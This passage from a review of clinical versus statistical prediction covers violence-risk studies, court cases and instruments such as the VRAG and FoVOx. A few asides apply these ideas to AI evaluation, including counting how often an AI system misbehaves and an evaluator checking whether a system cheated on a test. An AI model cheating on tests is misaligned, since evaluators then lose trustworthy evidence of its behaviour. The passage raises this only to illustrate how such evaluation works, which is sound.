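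The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to affect its overall accuracy. But many different rare facts can together apply to a lot of people. If there were 50 such facts and each applied independently to one person in 500, at least one would apply to almost one person in ten.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but explain why it seldom carries over to predictions about behavior. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast cannot easily go out. A parole board that makes an exception for a prisoner because he seems to have matured cannot be sure that he has, or that maturity will keep him out of trouble.

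They also argue that experts must usually be wrong when they disagree with a formula, because experts rarely outperform formulas overall. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases and disagree in 100. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right. If the expert were right in 60 of the 100, the expert would make 20 more correct predictions than the formula.

Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this reasoning. Many disagreements come from the expert's uneven weighting and involve no special fact. Suppose 20 of the 100 disagreements are over real broken legs and the expert is right in 16 of them, but the expert is right in only 28 of the other 80. The expert is then right in 44 disagreements and the formula in 56, yet banning exceptions for broken legs would make the expert's predictions worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated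 the two kinds of disagreement. They suggest that experts should depart from a formula only when the reason is very clear.

A few experiments have given people a rule and let them try to improve on it. In one by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants picked which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it. Dawes and colleagues caution that such experiments cover only a few settings.

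Experts see too many "broken leg" exceptions partly because they remember when an exception would have prevented a mistake and forget when it would have caused one. They may also treat a common fact as a special one. When the University of Oregon's psychology department began automatically rejecting applicants below a cut-off score, Dawes secretly sent his colleagues the applications of some who had a strength that the score missed. His colleagues did not notice, and rated none of these applicants high enough for a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength.

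### Whether a group's rate applies to one person

Some critics reject any use of formulas to predict what individuals will do. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, causes in that person's own life make it certain whether he will reoffend, and someone who knew them all could predict the outcome.

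But nobody knows all the causes. Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers and one that has five. The chamber that comes up will be either loaded or empty, but it would still be foolish to think the choice doesn't matter. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, pointed out that the objection would also rule out clinical experience. If every patient were unique in the relevant sense, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients.

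Choosing the group can be difficult. Grove and Meehl use the example of Meehl's own risk, at age 75, of dying within a year. The risk goes up if the group includes only men with his heart-valve damage, and down again if it includes only those who also walk five miles a day. Each figure is correct for its group. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate, but there is no sharp cutoff for how many are enough.

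In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke made a statistical version of the objection, using the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), an actuarial instrument that sorts offenders into nine risk categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 offenders, or 35%, had been violent again. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, the usual way to show how far off a rate could be because of chance. The interval was 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual in it, and they concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

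Imrey and Dawid (2015) show in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that Hart and his coauthors got the wide interval by entering a group size of one into a standard formula for the uncertainty of a group's rate. The reoffending rate in a group of one can only be 0% or 100%, so it cannot be 35%. Changing the group size also does not make a formula about groups apply to individuals.

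Imrey and Dawid use two imaginary populations to show that no better formula could have fixed the calculation. In one, everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, which matches Allport's view, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If researchers pick two people at random from either population, the chance is 36% that both reoffend, 48% that exactly one does, and 16% that neither does. The probabilities are also the same in both populations for larger samples. If researchers observe each person only once, they cannot tell which population they are studying, so they cannot measure how much individuals differ from their group's rate.

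An instrument provides the average risk of people with similar scores, which Imrey and Dawid call an "individualized" risk. A court can use it without knowing how individuals in the group differ. If courts can tell high-risk groups from low-risk groups, they can prevent more violence while detaining fewer harmless people. Clinicians can't supply a precise risk for each unique person either, so anyone who insists on one would have to give up clinical judgment as well.

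Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had worked on the VRAG, made a more practical reply in a 2008 letter, *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* They cited more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related instrument, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries, in which the scores predicted violence well. They also pointed out that a clinician deciding whether to release a patient has to make a prediction anyway. Hart, Michie and Cooke answered that actuarial prediction had clearly done better in only about 45% of the studies in Grove and Meehl's review, which they thought was a poor reason to rely heavily on it in a single case. But in most of the other studies, the two methods did about equally well.

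Some concerns about individual cases remain valid despite this dispute. An instrument built on few cases gives uncertain rates even for groups, and two instruments can put the same person in different risk categories with no objective reason to prefer either. However, the problem that an individual's own risk can't be measured applies mainly to people. Researchers can't repeat a prisoner's release, but they can run the same AI system on the same task a hundred times and count how often it misbehaves. That count directly estimates the system's own propensity to misbehave on that task, though not on tasks they haven't tried.

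### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper to find out how far they disagreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition: something about a situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. This skill can develop only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has practiced for a long time with prompt, clear feedback.

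Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasters do not meet them. In a study by Tetlock, experts' forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review that found poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and court judges, and real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters.

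Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Experts can't judge their own skill by how confident they feel. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Skill at one task may also not extend to a closely related one. An AI evaluator could become good at telling from a transcript whether a system cheated on a test, because checking the files soon shows whether the evaluator was right. That would not make the evaluator good at predicting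 what the system will do months after release.

When cues are weak, even good feedback may not be enough for people to match a formula. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on 861 cases, and they still did much worse than a formula that weighted four test scores equally. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do clearly better here, because statistical analysis can find weak cues and a formula applies them consistently. They expect the same when outcomes are almost perfectly predictable and people fail only through lapses of attention.

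### When formulas fail

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for using a formula: the facts it uses are well chosen, people can measure the outcome reliably, many similar cases are available, the benefit justifies the cost, and circumstances are unlikely to change soon.

Statistical rules can become less accurate as circumstances change, which Recht considers their most worrying weakness. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but medical risk scores can stay the same for decades after they have stopped working well. Grove and Meehl argue that experts also learned from old cases, and that equal-weight formulas have no precise weights to go out of date. Their argument is stronger for ranking people than for calibration, which gets worse whenever violence becomes more or less common.

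People can update a formula, and they can use data from similar settings to do it. Dawes and colleagues describe a study by Rubin of how 82 law schools could predict students' grades from their college grades and admissions test scores. Rubin calculated weights for each school, then moved them part of the way toward the average for all the schools. The following year, these adjusted weights generally predicted grades better than either the school's own weights or the overall average. Evaluators with few outcomes for a new AI system could adjust its weights toward the average for earlier systems in the same way, if the systems are similar enough.

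Open-ended questions still need an expert, because a formula can only choose among answers that someone has already listed. But Grove and Meehl point out that choosing a treatment involves predicting that it will work. Once experts have proposed several treatments, researchers can record each treatment's results and compare them statistically.

Missing or distorted outcomes are harder to deal with, because people often act on their own predictions. Dawes and colleagues mention a study of violence on a psychiatric ward in which staff may have taken precautions with the patients they expected to be violent. If the precautions prevented violence, correct predictions would look like false alarms.

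A formula built from such records could be dangerously wrong. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients who make threats would attack someone if no one intervened, but the staff watch these patients closely and prevent 30 of the attacks. The records will show that 10% of these patients were violent. If 10% of the other patients were violent too, a formula fitted to the records would give threats no weight. A hospital that used the formula to decide whom to watch would stop watching patients who make threats, and might discover the mistake only after one of them attacked someone.

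## What happened after clinicians called people dangerous

Detaining people because they are predicted to be dangerous leaves almost no evidence of whether the prediction was right. But twice, in the 1960s and 1970s, American court rulings forced secure hospitals to give up hundreds of patients whom psychiatrists had wanted to keep.

### The Baxstrom and Dixon patients

*Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (Steadman, 1973) describes the first case. Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault, with a maximum sentence of three years. In 1961 the state moved him to Dannemora, a hospital for mentally ill convicts. His sentence ran out that December, but the state kept him there because psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary civil hospital. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, partly because other patients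 facing commitment could ask a jury to decide whether they were dangerous. A jury then freed Baxstrom, who died during epileptic seizures a few weeks later.

After the ruling, New York moved 967 patients from Dannemora and a similar hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff were afraid of them. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for about four years. For the detailed results, their team used the records of 246 patients: all 47 women and about a fifth of the 920 men.

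In this sample, 20% had a recorded assault of any kind within four years, so if keeping a patient at Dannemora amounted to predicting an assault, the prediction was wrong about four times in five. Most of the patients with a recorded assault committed their first one inside the civil hospital. Of the 121 who spent time in the community, police arrested 21 and courts convicted nine, over an average of more than two years. The only felony convictions were for grand larceny, possession of a dangerous weapon and robbery. Of all 967 patients, only 26 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane during the follow-up.

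The Pennsylvania case, *Dixon v. Attorney General of Commonwealth of Pa* (1971), began when seven patients at Farview State Hospital sued on behalf of everyone confined there under the same section of the state's mental health law. The sociologists Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed the 586 patients who left Farview as a result. Over about four years, roughly 14% of those who reached the community were violent, according to arrest and hospital records.

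### What the forced transfers could show

Both studies revealed false positives that continued detention would have hidden. *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, a 1981 book by the psychologist John Monahan, explains why such evidence is scarce. Police refer some people for commitment because of a recent dangerous act, and nobody knows how many of them would go on to be violent. Finding out would require leaving some of them uncommitted and seeing what happened. Courts occasionally create that opportunity by accident. In a later California case described in the magazine Reason, a hospital psychologist tracked "sexually violent predators" who had gone free on technical grounds. He expected many to reoffend, but his results undermined the case for detaining them. A developer that withholds an AI system because evaluators consider it dangerous also loses the chance to see how it behaves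 in use.

The forced transfers are weaker evidence about how well a psychiatrist can assess a new patient. The Baxstrom patients were 47 on average and had spent an average of 14 continuous years in hospitals for the criminally insane. A man who was dangerous at 33 might no longer be at 47. Steadman warned that these patients did not resemble the people then entering such hospitals. The felony defendants in his next study were 30 on average.

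Steadman also had to infer each prediction from the decision to keep the patient, because no psychiatrist had written down that a particular patient would assault someone within four years. Half of the Baxstrom patients were still in civil hospitals in 1970, where staff may have prevented some assaults.

Testing whether psychiatrists can tell dangerous patients from harmless ones also requires following patients they considered safe. Steadman had such a group: 359 patients whom the same two hospitals had transferred with psychiatric approval in the two years before the ruling. In their first four years in civil hospitals, 6% of these patients had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients.

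Steadman emphasized that both groups did well and that the psychiatrists had been too cautious. But the patients they held back were more than three times as likely to have an assault on record, so the psychiatrists may have been partly right about who was riskier. Age could explain much of the difference. The approved men were ten years older on average, and more of the approved patients died during the follow-up, which left them less time to assault anyone.

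A simple statistical rule would also have raised many false alarms. Steadman's team scored each patient's criminal history from 0 to 15, counting factors including earlier prison terms and convictions for violence. The men who went back to a hospital for the criminally insane averaged 9.2, compared with 6.0 for all the men. Yet more than 90% of the patients who scored 9 or higher never went back, because so few patients went back at all.

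### "One out of three"

In his book, Monahan reviewed these and similar studies and concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one of every three predictions of violence. He limited this conclusion to predictions covering several years, about people in institutions who had already been violent and had a diagnosis of mental illness. Many who later cited the figure left out those limits.

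The figure is a positive predictive value, so it depends heavily on the base rate. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, shows this with a study from Monahan's review, in which Kozol and colleagues followed 435 people for five years and found that only 11% were violent. Of the 49 people clinicians had expected to be violent, 35% were, which fits "one out of three". Of the 386 they had expected to be safe, only 8% were violent. The clinicians' warnings were therefore informative, but the clinicians missed about 31 people who were violent and correctly identified only 17.

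Mossman reanalyzed the four studies in Monahan's review that had followed both people clinicians considered dangerous and people they considered safe. The average AUC was 0.67, better than chance, but the results ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.82. Each study had recorded only a yes-or-no judgment, so Mossman had to assume how accurate the clinicians would have been at other cut-offs. Four results this varied can't establish a typical level of accuracy, but they contradict the common reading of Monahan's figure, that clinicians' long-term predictions were worthless.

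### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

Both sides cited Monahan's figure in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before he could receive a death sentence, the jury also had to find a probability that he would commit further violent crimes and be "a continuing threat to society". His four earlier convictions were for nonviolent offenses involving drugs and unlawful possession of firearms.

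Two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, testified for the state without having examined Barefoot. The prosecutor described him in a long hypothetical question, and both answered that such a man would probably be violent again. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". Monahan's book instead recommended stating a probability over a definite period, such as a 50% chance of an assault within two weeks, and letting lawmakers decide whether that was high enough to act on. The jury deliberated for an hour, and Barefoot received a death sentence.

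The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice White, writing for five of the nine justices, gave several reasons for allowing the testimony. The Court had already accepted future dangerousness as a ground for a death sentence, and that ordinary jurors could judge it, so he saw little sense in barring psychiatrists from giving their views. Judges and parole boards also routinely had to predict behavior when deciding on bail, sentencing and release. He added that the usual rules of evidence let a jury hear relevant testimony and decide how much weight to give it, after cross-examination and testimony from the other side's experts.

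White's third reason concerned the research. The American Psychiatric Association had told the court that about two in three long-term predictions of violence by psychiatrists were wrong. White replied that some psychiatrists disagreed, and that even the association claimed only that such predictions were wrong "most of the time", not always. He added that Monahan, who had once thought prediction impossible, now believed it might be justified in some circumstances. White thought the defense could explain all these doubts to the jury.

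Justice Blackmun dissented, and two other justices joined the main parts of his opinion. He was willing to admit such testimony in a lawsuit over money, but thought that a death sentence required more reliable evidence. He feared that jurors would be too impressed by a doctor to discount the testimony. He also argued that anyone with the relevant statistics could predict long-term violence at least as well as a psychiatrist. A lower court had relied on the fact that predictions improve when someone has a pattern of repeated violence. Blackmun accepted the link but answered that Barefoot had no such pattern.

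Blackmun went too far when he wrote that Holbrook and Grigson had at most a one in three chance of being right. Monahan's figure came from patients with a history of violence and mental illness, so it doesn't give the probability for a man with a different history. But Blackmun had good reason to doubt that the trial would expose weak testimony. Barefoot's lawyers called no expert of their own, and Texas law provided only $500 for a poor defendant's investigation and experts. When the lawyers asked about the research in cross-examination, Holbrook said he disagreed with it. Grigson said he did not know most of the studies and that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted their conclusions, although the American Psychiatric Association accepted them.

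Mossman notes that ten years later, in *Heller v. Doe*, the Supreme Court said that psychiatric predictions of violence by mentally ill people "are inaccurate".

### Patients from an emergency room

A study also published in 1993 gave a more favorable picture. Mulvey (2005), in *Assessing the Likelihood of Future Violence in Individuals with Mental Illness*, identifies three problems with the earlier research. The patients were often unlike those clinicians usually see. Researchers often inferred predictions from official decisions, as Steadman had done, and often measured violence by arrests and returns to hospital, which miss much of it.

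Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner designed the study reported in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (1993) to avoid these problems. They recruited patients arriving at the emergency department of a psychiatric hospital in a large city, and asked the clinicians there how concerned they were about future violence. They then followed 357 patients whom the clinicians considered likely to be violent, and compared each with a patient of the same age, race, sex and admission status about whom the clinicians were less concerned.

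The researchers interviewed the patients every two months for six months. They also checked official records and interviewed someone who knew each patient's life well. They counted a patient as violent if any of these sources reported that the patient had laid hands on another person or threatened someone with a weapon. By this measure, 53% of the patients who had worried the clinicians were violent, compared with 36% of the others.

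Patients who concerned the clinicians thus had about double the odds of violence. This difference reflects what the clinicians' judgment added to basic facts, such as that young patients are more often violent than old ones, because the matching controlled for those facts. According to Mulvey, the difference remained after the researchers also accounted for each patient's history of violence.

The table compares this result with the two earlier studies that also followed a group whom clinicians had considered safer.

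| | Violent among those considered dangerous | Violent among the others | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadman's two groups | 20% | 6% | 4 years |
| Kozol and colleagues | 35% | 8% | 5 years |
| Lidz and colleagues | 53% | 36% | 6 months |

Both columns rise sharply, so the rise in the first does not by itself show that clinicians had become far more accurate. Even the patients who caused less concern in 1993 were more often violent in six months than the Baxstrom patients were recorded as being in four years. Some of this difference comes from the patients themselves, and some from asking people about violence that never reached the police or a hospital. Some of the "false positives" in the earlier studies may therefore have been violent without anyone recording it, but so may some of the patients whom clinicians had considered safe. Better records would not necessarily have shown that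 clinicians were better at telling the two groups apart.

When the results are separated by sex, the clinicians predicted men's violence better than chance but not women's. Mulvey reports that both male and female clinicians consistently underestimated how likely the women were to be violent, at least partly because they pictured women's violence differently from men's.

Mulvey concludes that clinical judgment adds a moderate amount of valid information to the other facts of a case. This is more optimistic than the view that clinicians do no better than chance, but it doesn't justify anything like Grigson's certainty. It also doesn't show that clinicians can match a formula, because Lidz and colleagues compared patients with one another and didn't test the clinicians against a formula.

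Scoring clinicians' predictions as simply right or wrong can also misrepresent what they meant. Mulvey describes a clinician who thinks a man will be violent because he may go home, get drunk and beat his girlfriend. If she moves to another town and he joins Alcoholics Anonymous, the danger may largely disappear. A follow-up study would then count the prediction as a false alarm, unless the clinician had written down what kind of violence to expect and under what conditions.

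## Follow-up studies of violence-risk instruments

The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), one of the first actuarial instruments for predicting violence, studied 618 violent offenders with mental disorders from a maximum-security hospital in Ontario, Canada. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) describes how the developers followed the men for an average of 6.8 years after discharge and checked who faced a new charge or conviction for violence. They then looked for facts in the files that separated the men who did from the rest. They weighted each fact by how far the rate of violence among men with that characteristic differed from the rate in the whole group.

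The result was a list of 12 items. The table shows the lowest and highest points for each, taken from the State of Tennessee's scoring form, *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*.

| Item | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | −2 (yes) | +3 (no) |
| Trouble at elementary school | −1 (none) | +5 (severe) |
| Alcohol problems, including a parent's | −1 (none) | +2 (four or five signs) |
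| Marriage | −2 (ever married) | +1 (never) |
| Nonviolent criminal history | −2 (none) | +3 (long) |
| Failure on an earlier conditional release | 0 (no) | +3 (yes) |
| Age at the offense | −5 (39 or over) | +2 (26 or under) |
| Injury to the victim | −2 (death) | +2 (slight or none) |
| Female victim | −1 (yes) | +1 (no) |
| Personality disorder | −2 (no) | +3 (yes) |
| Schizophrenia | −3 (yes) | +1 (no) |
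| Psychopathy Checklist score | −3 (under 10) | +12 (35 or over) |

Some of the VRAG's weights look backwards. Killing the victim lowers the score, and so does having schizophrenia, although other research links severe mental illness to violence. This is because the developers compared violent offenders only with one another. A negative weight means that men with that characteristic were violent again less often than the rest of this group, so the weights could easily be wrong for people who have never been violent. Tennessee instructs its assessors not to give women a risk category, because research has not supported the VRAG's predictions for them.

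The total score places a person in one of nine bands. The manual's predicted rate for each band is the share of the original men in it who were violent again, which was 0% in the lowest band and 35% in the fifth.

Rossegger's team tested the VRAG's predictions on 206 men released in the Swiss canton of Zurich, following the original study's design as closely as possible. Over seven years, the VRAG ranked the men about as well as it had in other studies, with an AUC of 0.72. But only 18% were violent again, and the rates in the manual were much too high. In five of the nine bands, the gap was too large to attribute to chance, and the average error was about 21 percentage points.

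Part of the gap may come from the records. Swiss criminal records show a charge only while the case is under investigation, so the Zurich study probably missed some charges that would have counted in Canada. Courts had also ordered therapy for almost two-thirds of the men, which may have prevented some violence. The manual can also underestimate violence. In another replication that Rossegger and colleagues cite, 17% of the people in the lowest band were violent, although the manual's rate for that band is zero.

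### Three other designs

The HCR-20's developers chose 20 risk factors, ten of them historical, such as earlier violence, and the rest about the person's current state and future circumstances. Assessors decide the final rating by judgment, not from a table of rates. Nobody can check the calibration of that rating, because "high" does not correspond to a specific rate. Cornish, Lewis and colleagues (2019) reported in *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* that a first HCR-20 assessment takes about 15 hours of staff time.

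The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed patients discharged from ordinary American psychiatric hospitals, led to an instrument with a different structure, the classification tree. The VRAG scores everyone on the same items and adds up the points. In a tree, the answer to each question determines the next one, so a fact can count for young men and be ignored for everyone else. This lets a tree use combinations that a sum would miss, but it also divides the cases into small groups. Six yes-or-no questions can split 1,000 patients into 64 groups of about 16. If two more patients in a group of 16 were violent, the group's rate of violence would rise by 12.5 percentage points.

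*Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* (Wolf, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2018) discloses in detail how the researchers built FoVOx, a newer actuarial instrument. They used Swedish national records on 2,248 patients who left secure hospitals between 1992 and 2013. Before analyzing any data, they wrote down which risk factors they would consider and set the cut-offs at 5% and 20% risk of a violent crime within two years. The final formula uses 12 facts that hospitals and courts already record.

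In the formula, a previous violent crime multiplies the rate of new violent crime by 3.2, and a history of drug use disorder multiplies it by 2.2, so a man with both has about seven times the rate of an otherwise identical man with neither. Being female multiplies the rate by 0.43, and having had a job before admission multiplies it by 0.56. The developers published all these numbers, so other researchers can recalculate any prediction. Cornish's team needed at most 15 minutes to score a patient from the records.

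Wolf and colleagues also reported calibration. Within two years, 3% of the low-risk group, 11% of the medium-risk group and 37% of the high-risk group had committed a violent crime. All three figures fall within the ranges that define the groups. However, the formula had been derived from these same patients' records.

### Pooled results

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known summary of how these instruments perform on new cases. It combined 73 samples from 13 countries, with almost 25,000 people followed for an average of about four years. It counted people as flagged if the instrument rated them at moderate or high risk.

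The instruments designed to predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72. They flagged 92% of the people who went on to be violent but cleared only 36% of those who did not. In the median sample, 41% of the people flagged went on to be violent, as did 9% of those cleared.

The median base rate of violence was 32%. A flagged person's chance of violence was 41%, and a cleared person's was 9%, so clearance was much more informative than a flag. Among 1,000 people at this base rate, such an instrument would clear about 270, of whom about 26 would be violent. It would flag the other 730, of whom more than 400 would not be violent.

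The low cut-off and the base rate each explain part of this pattern. If the base rate were 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only 14% of flagged people would be violent. Fazel and colleagues expect such lower figures in general psychiatry. They conclude that nobody should decide on detention or release from a score alone, and suggest using the instruments to screen out people at low risk.

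Later reviews found similar accuracy. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* covered 36 instruments and 10,460 people discharged from secure hospitals. For the four instruments with enough independent tests, the pooled AUCs for violence ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The VRAG and the full HCR-20 both had an AUC of 0.69, while the HCR-20's ten historical items alone had the highest, 0.72. That figure comes from only three studies, and the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the other ten items improved the ranking.

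The quality of the research was poor. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only the study that introduced FoVOx reported calibration. The reviewers acknowledge that their rating method, which came from general medicine, may be too strict for research on crime. Because almost every study received the same rating, the ratings also can't be used to tell which results deserve more trust. But some of the problems were basic. Nineteen studies had fewer than 100 people, and 47 measured violence by new offenses, which leaves out violence the police never hear about.

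The VRAG's developers published a revised version, the VRAG-R, in 2013, using a larger sample that included most of the original men. It still has 12 items, and an assessment takes one to four hours, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*. Au and Benassi (2026) combined 15 studies of the VRAG-R, with 3,932 people, and found a pooled AUC of 0.72 for violent offending and 0.65 for sexual offending. The VRAG-R did not predict violence inside institutions in either of the two studies that tested this. All 15 studies had a high risk of bias, and only two reported testing calibration.

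Studies repeatedly find an AUC of around 0.7, whether an instrument takes 15 minutes or 15 hours. A hospital may learn more about how to treat a patient from the longer assessment, but these studies give no reason to expect a better ranking of patients by risk.

### Why accuracy falls on new cases

Machine learning, in which a program searches the data for patterns and sets its own weights, seems to do much better, but only three of the 38 studies reviewed in *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) had tested a model on outside data. The review covers 40 models and gives a range of AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99, although its full list also includes 0.63 and 0.65. The table shows the results on outside data, with FoVOx for comparison.

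| Model | AUC in development | AUC on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| US reoffending model, 6 months | 0.85 | 0.69 (another place) |
| US reoffending model, 2 years | 0.78 | 0.68 (another place) |
| US model of violent crime | 0.81 | 0.77 (later period) |
| US model of violent behavior, using written text | 0.98 | 0.91 (another place) |
| FoVOx, 2 years | 0.77 | 0.71 (later patients) |

The usual cause of such a drop is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Suppose a hospital has records on 10 violent patients, covering 50 traits that have nothing to do with violence, such as birth month or eye color. Half of all people have each trait. By luck alone, about five of the 50 traits will be present in at least eight of the patients or absent in at least eight. A program searching for predictors would select these five, but they would be useless for predicting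 violence in the next group of patients.

A model is more likely to overfit when it uses many predictors and the data include few violent people. For complex models, Kozhevnikova and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 20 violent cases per predictor, but half of the models they reviewed had fewer than ten. One Canadian model of violence in hospital used 67 predictors and only 26 violent cases. Its reported AUC was 0.91, but nobody had tested it elsewhere. The reviewers recommend none of the models, and they advise simpler statistical methods for ordinary records. In one study they reviewed, machine learning predicted sexual offending no better than standard regression.

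Developers can look for overfitting by drawing many random samples from their own cases and checking how much the results vary. Wolf and colleagues did this with 100 samples, and FoVOx's two-year sensitivity at the 20% cut-off fell only from 55% to 51%. But this check cannot show how well an instrument will work on a different group of patients, because every sample comes from the original group.

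Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, tested FoVOx on 767 Swedish patients discharged between 2014 and 2023. Sensitivity at the same cut-off was only 22%. The weaker ranking explains part of this fall, but the new patients were also a different group. Courts had sentenced all of them to psychiatric care, and the researchers began follow-up only after outpatient supervision had also ended. Few of them scored above 20%, so people with lower scores committed most of the violent crimes. The predicted rates were still close to the observed ones, though slightly too low over two years.

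A change of population can make it harder to rank patients by risk, even without overfitting. OxMIV, a related instrument for general psychiatric patients, had an AUC of 0.89 in an early external validation. *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour* reported an AUC of 0.67 in a later test on 637 Dutch patients. All of them had schizophrenia or a related disorder, most were men, and their average age was 27, so diagnosis, sex and age could do little to distinguish them. The Dutch study also used several sources of information about violence instead of relying on convictions, so the instrument had to predict a broader outcome.

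Researchers can correct wrong predicted rates by recalibration, which means adjusting a formula to the outcomes in the new setting. OxRec, a Swedish instrument for released prisoners, needed recalibration in the Netherlands, and its predicted rates then matched the observed ones. To improve the ranking as well, researchers have to change the formula itself. Sivak's team added facts such as treatment with the drug clozapine, and the AUC rose to 0.77, the same as in the original development study. The new formula has so far been tested only on the cases used to build it, so some of the gain will probably disappear in new cases.

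### Tests by an instrument's own designers

Results also depend on who does the testing. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) compared studies written or co-written by an instrument's designer with studies by independent researchers, using 104 samples with about 30,000 people in total. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the same measure as in the intensive-care comparison of physicians and scoring systems. The ratio was 6.2 in the designers' studies and 3.1 in the independent ones.

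For example, an instrument that wrongly flags 40% of the people who will not offend would correctly flag 81% of those who will if its odds ratio were 6.2, but only 67% if it were 3.1.

Designers can profit from good results by selling manuals, running training courses or testifying as experts. None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator among the authors disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Still, the gap between designers' results and those of independent researchers does not prove biased reporting. Designers may train their raters better and follow the manual more closely. Violent offending was also the only outcome in 9 of their 12 samples, compared with 39 of the independent researchers' 92, and instruments generally predict violence better than other crime.

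The size of the effect is also in dispute. The VRAG's designers reviewed the studies of their own instruments and found no difference, though Singh and colleagues point out that the designers did no statistical test. One of the further analyses by Singh's team did not show a clear effect either. But a hospital choosing an instrument has little reason to rely on the designers' figures when independent ones exist. This also applies to FoVOx, since two of its developers, Fazel and Sariaslan, co-authored the 2026 test.

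### What "high risk" means

Even when an instrument ranks people well, a "high risk" rating does not correspond to a fixed rate of violence. Across 57 samples totaling 13,045 people, the median rate of violence in the high-risk group was 13% a year. The rate was below 6.5% in a quarter of the samples and above 19% in another quarter. For the VRAG alone, the yearly rate among people who scored 14 or more ranged from 6.5% to 75%.

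Some of the extreme figures come from very short studies. If 5% of a group are violent in one month, multiplying by twelve gives a yearly rate of 60%, even if most of the violence happens soon after the assessment. But some of the differences between groups were real. High-risk groups were violent more often where people outside them were too, as base rates predict. Rates were also higher when assessors used structured professional judgment to label people high-risk. Structured professional judgment and actuarial instruments rank people about equally well, so researchers probably set a looser cut-off for "high risk" on the actuarial ones.

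A court told only that a man is "high risk" cannot tell whether his chance of violence in the next year is nearer to 5% or 50%. A percentage from the instrument's manual is no more reliable if it comes from a population with a different base rate. The court needs the rate of violence among people with similar scores in its own region, over a stated period, but few places have collected that data.

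The evidence supports ranking people, and clearing those at the bottom, better than it supports singling out those who will be violent. In the 2026 test of FoVOx, the 20% cut-off missed almost four-fifths of the patients who committed a violent crime within two years. The 5% cut-off flagged 90% of them and still cleared 35% of those who did not. A hospital could use the lower cut-off to decide who needs a longer assessment. Detaining everyone above it would be much harder to justify, since even in the original study only 19% of patients above it committed a violent crime.

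## How instruments are scored, overridden and acted on in practice

Researchers who test an instrument train their raters and replace those who score unreliably. In court, the rater often works for one side. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested experimentally whether this affects the scores.

In one study, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists received free training on two instruments, and 108 of them later returned for paid work scoring case files. One instrument was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which is scored out of 40 and supplies the most heavily weighted item in the VRAG. The other was the Static-99R, which is scored out of 12 and predicts sexual reoffending from facts such as the number of earlier offenses.

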